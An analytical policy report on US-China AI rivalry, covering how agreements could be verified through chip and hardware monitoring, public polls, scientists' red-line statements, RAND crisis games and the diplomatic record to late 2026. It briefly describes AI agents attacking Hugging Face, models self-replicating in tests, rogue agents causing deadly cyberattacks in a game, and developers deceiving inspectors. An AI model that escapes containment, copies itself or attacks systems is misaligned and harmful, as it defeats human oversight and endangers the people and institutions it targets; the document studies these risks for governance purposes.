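Both obstacles are severe for cyber-offence. Training a hacking agent looks much like training a programming assistant. An inspector would learn more from test results, but a realistic test can produce a list of unrepaired flaws in real software. A rival that saw flaws that an intelligence agency was keeping secret could repair or exploit them. A ban on attacking certain targets, such as hospitals, would be easier to check because the victims would supply the evidence, though they might not know whom to blame. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

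Testing how persuasive a chatbot is requires only volunteers and access to the chatbot, which is often public, so the test exposes few secrets. But a developer can show inspectors one version and use another, which it could make more persuasive through its instructions or extra training. Neither requires a large data centre. To find out whether a government was manipulating people, inspectors would have to read private conversations, which few countries would let a rival do.

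Limits on replication look easier to verify. A copy running on a machine whose owner never agreed to it is clearly a violation, though no inspector could certify that a capable model lacks the skills to replicate, since they are the skills of a system administrator. Inspectors could also check that a model has no way out of its data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it promising to use strong security to keep a model's weights in one place and then watch that place closely. A developer that keeps its models secret already wants to secure their weights, so it would have to do little extra to allow this inspection. This doesn't help with open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

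### Checking chips and training runs

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concern computer chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones and few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart survey how the United States and China could check each other's AI development if both were willing.

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Future chips might report their approximate location by timing signals exchanged with servers in known places. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

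Inspectors who locate a chip would still need to learn what it is doing. A data centre could keep a record of its jobs and let inspectors rerun a sample in a facility both sides trust, though that facility would be hard to build. A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything outside. They could still answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange huge numbers of updates. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

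To verify test results, the two sides could use a protected part of a chip that runs only code they have both approved. They could use it to confirm that the model being tested is the one in use, without revealing its weights. Current chips may not withstand an attack by a government, and even a secure test is of little use if its questions are poor.

Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified soon if governments wanted them enough, although most of the technical methods need years of research. Until then, they say, physical access can often substitute for technology. But Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse that access. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers are less intrusive, and could reveal a secret hacking project that counting chips would miss.

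In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose avoiding the trade-off with a device attached to the chip. A small processor in a tamper-resistant case would monitor the AI chip and report only whether its activity complied with the agreed rules. It could also block forbidden computations.

The rivals would then have to trust the device. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in encryption standards, and a Chinese buyer would have the same worry about an American processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting in two processors, one from each side, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ. Alternatively, each side could build the protective case for the other's chips. An international body could also take apart a sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged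 and the body examined one in every thousand devices, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that was sabotaged.

These devices could report that a training run was too large, but they could not easily distinguish a security test from an attack, or a campaign speech from propaganda. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that misuse often depends on what people do with the result of a computation.

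### Which agreement gives a cheat the least

The same hardware could support two kinds of agreement. In a *verification-based* agreement, chips report their activity and governments respond to violations. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires the consent of most or all parties.

Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would usually be more stable than a ruleset, although a ruleset sounds safer. If one side starts cheating under a verification-based agreement, the other can immediately abandon the limits too. Under a ruleset, a side that had secretly learned to disable the restrictions could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed restricted. A ruleset would be better only if a few hours of cheating could be decisive. It would also prevent the sudden free-for-all that might follow the collapse of a verification-based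 agreement.

In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. *P* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *W* is the first defector's chance of winning. Cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement if *U*(1 − *P*)*W* is less than 1. With *U* = 1.5 and *P* = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as *W* is below 74 per cent. At *U* = 2 the limit drops to 56 per cent, so stability depends heavily on how much each side values winning.

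By the same formula, if *U* is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is above one in three, cheating would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to produce a lead. Catastrophe here includes harm from the rival's system as well as one's own, because cheating restarts the whole race. The risk can therefore deter a state that is confident in its own safeguards, provided it expects its rival to respond.

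The least realistic assumption is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3, the 74 per cent limit falls to about 68 per cent, because the defector loses less if its attempt to win fails. Aarne and Petrie recognise that this would make cheating more tempting. The change doesn't overturn their comparison between the two agreements, which depends on how long the honest side takes to react.

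### Watching a rival without its consent

Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to know what the other is building, and it relies largely on spying to find out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies would often misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but those counts miss progress that comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed less hardware than they expected. The work might also be spread over too many laboratories for spies to follow.

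A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack, or it might miss a real project. A spy who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal the method, so surveillance meant to stabilise the race could speed it up.

The argument is strongest against a policy of attacking as soon as a rival seems close to success. An agreement with inspections would have many of the same blind spots, but a government that saw something suspicious could ask for an explanation before attacking. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese spies can penetrate American laboratories more easily than American spies can penetrate Chinese ones, although the open release of Chinese models gives the United States some of the information its spies would miss.

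### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals will trust the missing verification methods more if they develop them together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine what each side would risk by doing joint research. It could make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden weakness. For instance, training models on human feedback made them safer to use but also more useful. Research on whether a model can help build biological weapons could reveal what a government knows about those weapons.

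Bucknall and colleagues find that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are among the most suitable subjects for rivals to research together. A rival learns little about training a stronger model from a better camera seal or method of identifying chips. The design could still contain a hidden weakness, so both sides have reason to examine every part of it.

Technical cooperation between rivals has Cold War precedents. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, and in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The paper weighs the risks of sharing but does not measure the benefits, so the subjects it favours are the safest to share, but not necessarily the ones that would reduce danger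 most.

### Two designs for an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

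The draft would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After two more years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and governments had strong controls on misuse.

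The draft justifies all this on the grounds that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be intolerable. It concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025. If both governments were certain that any superintelligence would destroy them, neither would want to cheat, and they would need inspectors mainly for other countries. The elaborate checks are meant for governments that fear superintelligence but still suspect that somebody, perhaps themselves, could control it.

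The draft preserves access to existing AI. Existing models can already hack, persuade people and copy themselves in tests, so the draft would slow the growth of these capabilities without removing them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar cap on computation and asks how it should end. None of the eight earlier agreements Finke surveys includes criteria for judging whether its purpose has been achieved. Under Finke's proposal, the cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes the withdrawal clause because a country outside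 the agreement might catch up.

The conditions for relaxing the cap are hard to specify. A period without AI accidents would be easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident, and a safe record under restrictions doesn't show that AI would be safe without them. A panel of experts could judge the risk more directly, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke also mentions limits on specific capabilities, such as self-replication or a certain level of hacking. These would target the dangerous capabilities directly and might never need relaxing, but nobody has defined the levels precisely enough to stop developers from gaming them.

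Finke assumes that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that the more they fear it, the less they will insist on verification and sovereignty. The second assumption is right if they fear their own systems, but a government that mostly fears being left behind by a cheating rival will insist on more verification, as the jump from 50 to 97 per cent in the payoff model shows.

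The two designs also differ in how long the fear has to last. Finke's parties need to be frightened when they sign, and can change their minds five years later. The drawback is that developers know when the agreement will end and can prepare to race. The longer ban has no fixed end date, but governments would have to stay frightened for what might be decades in which no disaster happened, partly because the ban was working.

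### Restraint without an agreement

A leading state might try to reassure its rivals without a treaty, and *Demonstrating Restraint* examines which American gestures would convince them. The motive is to avoid a preventive attack, which is closer to deterrence than to shared danger, but in both cases rivals have to believe that the restraint is real.

Spending money on a peaceful gesture would prove little, because an aggressive government would spend just as much to avoid attack until it was strong enough to dominate. A public promise is only slightly better, because the officials who made it may leave, and a country that no longer needs allies has less reason to protect its reputation.

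Building AI that cannot or will not help with an attack would be more convincing, but rivals would have to verify that every known American system has this limitation and that no secret system exists. They might need to track much of the country's computing power to be sure, so the United States would have to accept inspection even if it acted alone.

The study's more original idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if America attacked. Other countries could then check where the chips are instead of having to judge American intentions. The arrangement might still fail if advanced AI made the chips cheap to replace, or if American forces could seize them before the host destroyed them.

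Such measures wouldn't have to convince rivals completely. A government that doubts whether AI can deliver overwhelming power, or expects to catch up within a few years, may need only modest reassurance to decide against a war.

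## Surveys, expert statements and crisis games: how exposed people think they are

Leaders act on the danger they think they face, which may differ from the actual danger. They also act on what they expect the rival to do, and in a trust dilemma that expectation can determine their choice. Evidence about these beliefs comes from opinion polls, statements signed by scientists, and games in which officials handle an imaginary crisis.

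### American opinion

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Only the second answer clearly expresses a fear of losing control, because the first could refer to Chinese hackers, local criminals or an American company.

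An Associated Press-NORC poll published the following week found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This suggests that the public fears its own side's systems more than falling behind, but people rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

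When pollsters ask about a trade-off, the answer depends on how they describe the cost. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters chose careful development over rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China". A Politico poll in September 2026, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), made the cost more explicit. It found that 63 per cent saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. An older poll by America's New Majority Project also found that the prospect of China taking the lead weakened support for restrictions, although rapid development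 remained a minority position.

None of these questions mentions what China would do in return. Someone who favours reciprocal restraint would oppose slowing down alone but support doing so with China, so Politico's split could conceal a majority for an agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, but it did not ask about a pause that China had joined.

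Many Americans also misjudge who is ahead. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. The mistake could matter politically, because people who believe China is ahead would see a joint freeze as locking in its lead.

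### Why Chinese answers are hard to compare

Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites an unnamed survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The closest American figure is from Quinnipiac, which found that 34 per cent expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. The gap is probably real, but Xinhua is a state news agency and the questions differ. Neither survey measures fear of losing control of AI, since people can expect it to be useful on balance and still think it might one day escape.

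A closer match dates from 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for Long-term AI, a Chinese research group, found that 27 per cent of its respondents supported that pause and another 6 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models. An American survey put support for a pause at 51 per cent. But over 90 per cent of the Chinese respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. They may have wanted control as much as Americans did, but expected it to come from regulation rather than a pause.

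The most relevant Chinese result comes from a 2024 survey of students at elite universities. About 61 per cent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 26 per cent thought it would be safe regardless. Existential risk ranked third among their worries, behind surveillance and misinformation. These students may one day run Chinese AI companies or ministries, but their views are a poor guide to those of the general public or the people in charge now.

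Respondents in China may also hesitate to tell a stranger that a technology their government promotes is dangerous. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) describes a survey by Emory University and the Carter Center in which 73 per cent of mainland Chinese saw the United States as a threat to national security, with trade and economics their main concern. Yawei Liu of the Carter Center said that outsiders know little about where the Chinese public thinks the two countries can cooperate. Chinese worries about AI may be growing, but *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security* (Wong, 2026) describes anxiety about automation, which people can feel without having any view on whether AI will stay under its owners' control.

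Official opinion matters more than public opinion for an agreement, and it also differs more between China and America. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many in China, where the state could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it off, cutting internet access and detaining those responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely consider AI powerful but governable.

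If this is right, China's leaders assign a lower value to *s* than many Americans do. They could be overestimating their ability to contain a rogue system, especially one running on computers abroad, but that estimate would still guide their choice. As in the earlier example of unequal rivals, one confident side can be enough to make both sides build. Confident leaders can still take the risks seriously, though. The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about.

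### What AI researchers expect

Researchers know more about AI than the public does, but their answers are also sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10 per cent that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, and the mention of loss of control seems to have made people more worried.

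Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and they answered long before the incidents of 2026. They were estimating a danger to humanity, and Grace's figures don't show how much danger they saw to their own employer or country, or whether they would have supported stopping.

### The Beijing red lines and later statements

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on more specific dangers than the polls can show. At a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its red lines included AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, and systems that can autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks. The others concerned seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction,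 and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these abilities, but none of the red lines concerned persuading the public.

The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also names the US-based AI researcher Stuart Russell. They attended a meeting about extreme risks because they already took such risks seriously. Their agreement shows that the fear exists in both countries, but it is weak evidence of how common the fear is.

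It is even weaker evidence about governments. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but they did not commit to anything. Models have since copied themselves in laboratory tests and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, but no government had promised to do anything if such things happened.

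Signing a statement on AI risk is poor evidence of what a government thinks at the time, but it may influence the government's later views. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of China's AI safety body, CnAISDA, to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then attended the 2023 AI summit in Britain and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On this account, their participation helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy.

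The IDAIS meetings continued in Venice later in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. According to the list of past dialogues in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the Venice participants called AI safety a "global public good", while those in Shanghai concentrated on misalignment, the source of danger most likely to affect a system's own maker. Hinton and Yao were prominent in Shanghai too, so the later statements partly record the same people agreeing again.

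A separate appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, covers more kinds of exposure, including widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (children among them) and the loss of human control. A longer list can attract more signatures, but makes it harder to tell which danger a signatory would make sacrifices to avoid.

### An attack with no known culprit

Crisis games put people closer to a decision than surveys or statements do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a RAND game called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries had suffered similar attacks,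 and nobody knew who was responsible.

The response that players preferred depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

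Players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. But they found some measures that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In the second half of the game, set a week later, the organisers revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups then said that cooperation with China was vital, and wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for such a crisis. The players treated the danger as shared only after they learned that China was not responsible. A real government might not get such a clear answer. Hugging Face waited about a week to learn whose agents had attacked it in July 2026, and a government in a crisis over Taiwan might not be able to wait that long.

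Cooperation in an emergency is also different from restraint. The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and in every run some of them wanted to develop AI faster for cyberdefence. None of the capabilities or plans on RAND's resulting list would limit AI development, partly because RAND had asked how to respond to an attack, by which point it was too late to avoid building the system that caused it.

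### Games about rivals and races

Another RAND game sets the choice at an earlier stage. In Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans at any intellectual task) within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it first and asks for government support. The players were all on the same side, but those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The payoff model predicts this split among people who disagree about *s* and *l*. The views of the people in office may therefore matter as much as the average level of fear in the country.

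*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a model funded by the officials' own government to carry out cyberattacks. Restricting the model meant admitting a failure and hurting a national champion, and the government had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Then an equally capable open-weight model appeared, so any influence the government had over the first developer no longer solved the problem. The officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat with potential adversaries or only with trusted allies, which suggests that recognising a cross-border danger did not settle whether to help a rival meet it.

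A game's script can also rule out shared danger from the start. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in July 2026 in which members of two committees of the US House of Representatives defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing and attacked ports and logistics software. The resulting recommendations called for better defences and more intelligence on rivals' AI. The players could hardly have concluded anything else, because the game presented AI as dangerous only when China used it.

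The Intelligence Rising games give players more freedom. Teams representing governments and technology companies develop AI over several rounds, and can compete or make agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that corporate and national interests were hard to align. This supports the idea that rivals share the danger, but does not show that players managed to cooperate. The lessons also come from the recollections of the people who ran the games and decided the consequences of each move, and players may take risks with an imaginary world that they would not take with the real one.

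### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Polls probably exaggerate how much people would sacrifice, because respondents give up nothing by saying that safety comes first. Games may err in either direction. Players who want excitement may race too readily, while the reveal in Robot Insurgency makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality. Girven describes the aim of RAND's 52 sessions of nine scenarios as preparedness, not prediction, and it would be a mistake to read the results as forecasts.

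In both polls and games, Americans who accept that AI is dangerous become much less willing to hold back or cooperate when they think about China as the threat. The finding is more credible because it appears in both. The signed statements can't test it, since a scientist who puts rivalry first is unlikely to sign.

The evidence covers American reactions far better than Chinese ones. RAND's players in Robot Insurgency were advising an American president, and in Red Kraken a machine stood in for the Chinese government. How Chinese officials would react to an attack of unknown origin is therefore mostly guesswork, including whether they would suspect the United States as quickly as the American players suspected China. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that Chinese and American experts have quietly continued unofficial talks on loss of control and AI-enabled cyber threats.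 To learn more about Chinese reactions, these experts could play the same scenario with both governments represented and leave out the turn in which the organisers name the culprit.

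## Diplomatic record: what the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 they had taken a common position on nuclear weapons, started a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit what either country builds. Each government announced the agreements separately, so a point that both announced is much firmer than one that a single official described afterwards.

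### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

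McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American technical experts described the greatest shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about controls on AI chips. This is an insider's account, as McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, but it slightly oversimplifies who represented China. Although the foreign ministry was in charge, China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator also took part, according to Geopolitechs. China seems to have seen the meeting partly as a way to steady its relations with the United States, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of security risks.

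Six months later, at a summit in Lima in November 2024, the two governments reached their clearest agreement so far. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account of the meeting included the same commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

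The Lima statement is therefore parallel restraint, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country can still put AI into its nuclear command system as long as a person makes that decision. Neither gave up much, because a computer that could launch missiles by itself might respond a little faster but could also start a nuclear war by mistake. A mistaken launch endangers the country that makes it mainly because the other side would retaliate, so the statement reflects deterrence more than fear that AI would harm its owner directly.

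### The Beijing summit, May 2026

After President Trump returned to office, the two governments argued mostly about chips. AI safety returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but the White House had not formally announced one.

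The American account came from television interviews, which Geopolitechs quotes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The vulnerability he described is to third parties. Guo's statement, as Geopolitechs reports it, did not mention non-state actors, so there is no sign that China had accepted that purpose. Trump was less enthusiastic, saying it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

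A protocol of this kind would soon face the problem of open-weight models, which criminals can download. Both countries' policies help create the danger Bessent had named. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that American policy also favours such models. In its AI plan of July 2025, the US government credits them with "geostrategic value".

### The incident channel, September 2026

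By September the attack on Hugging Face had made the talks seem more urgent, but the two governments were also quarrelling about copied models. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the charge "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

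The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* says the United States reportedly hoped to use the talks to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, a danger to both countries. The United States had suggested that both governments ask their AI companies to "police themselves" and share information. It was also worried that China would develop its own equivalent of Mythos.

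On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Both officials mainly handle economic relations, so a trade dispute could easily disrupt the AI talks.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence".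 Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference in name is minor, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports what the other agreed to.

The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

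Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Sun argues that it requires only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities", not trust. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, a quick warning could help China disconnect the affected networks, and might persuade it that the attack was not deliberate. A similar message about an accidental gas release seems to have worked at Anzio in 1944, even between armies at war.

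In the payoff model, a warning reduces the harm a country suffers from its rival's system (*r*) but not from its own (*s*). The channel could therefore make an accident less dangerous for the other country without giving either country more reason to hold back.

The channel may also be hard to use. Berkowitz notes that the governments have not explained which incidents would justify a message. In mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach Chinese officials.

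Governments also depend on companies to tell them what has happened, and Lim and Kok point out that companies are not part of the arrangement. In the Hugging Face case, an official warning could have come only after most of the damage was done. A government might be slow to admit that a national champion had lost control of its product. And if an attack were deliberate, the attacker could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

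### The Shenzhen understanding, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping AI subject to human judgement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

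Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the exchange they had planned for that month. Neither the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention one.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the commitment, with different meanings. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If an officer ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version but violate the first. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than the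 "control" Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because an officer who spends two seconds approving a computer's recommendation is still involved.

The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Xi's words could cover such decisions, so Bessent may have been describing the same conversation in more detail. But China published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so this omission makes the new commitment much less certain.

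Before the Beijing summit, McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military area in which the two countries gave up the advantages of AI. They went further than McGuire expected if Bessent's strictest version of the agreement is right, but they gave up very little if the loosest version is, since neither is likely to want a computer to start a war by itself. Compliance with either version would be hard to check, because a country could change AI's role in its command systems without any visible sign.

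Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Which dangers the two governments have named

| Meeting | Named by both | Named only by the United States | Named only by China |
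|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI risks in general | Misuse, including by China | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear use without human control | None | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | None specifically | Non-state actors obtaining models | None |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | "Incidents", without a definition | Incidents that threaten national security | "Misuse and abuse" of AI |
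| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None specifically | Major military action without a human | AI escaping human control |

Accidental nuclear war is the only specific danger that both governments have publicly named in the same terms. Xi raised loss of control in his remarks, and Bessent did so less clearly in his speech, but neither government has committed to any specific action on it. Neither government's September list includes cyberattacks, although they were reportedly part of the American plans for the talks.

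The published commitments do not limit the development of any capability. They do not mention autonomous replication, which scientists from both countries called a red line in 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the American complaint about misuse probably included disinformation, so persuasion may have come up in Geneva, but the later announcements do not mention it.

State hacking is the most revealing omission. Keeping AI tools away from criminals would leave American and Chinese intelligence agencies free to use the same tools against each other. Both governments value this espionage, so they would give up much more by banning it than by agreeing to a rule against terrorists. The two governments have been most willing to limit activities they had little wish to pursue, as with missiles and nuclear tests.

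### How ambitious the talks should be

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous hacking skills, for help with weapons of mass destruction, and for errors that could damage infrastructure. The other side could adopt whatever it found useful. This would not require trust or inspections, because a good test is worth using even if the rival ignores it. They also want to keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks, since a dispute over either could take up the whole meeting, as chips did in Geneva.

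This plan is weak because it deals only with what each side would do alone. Each government might be willing to slow a dangerous kind of research, but only if the other did too, and neither would learn the other's intentions by comparing test methods. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines and limits on release might come later, after the two sides had built some trust. That is reasonable if the danger grows slowly, but if it grows quickly, the governments could be without an agreement when they need one.

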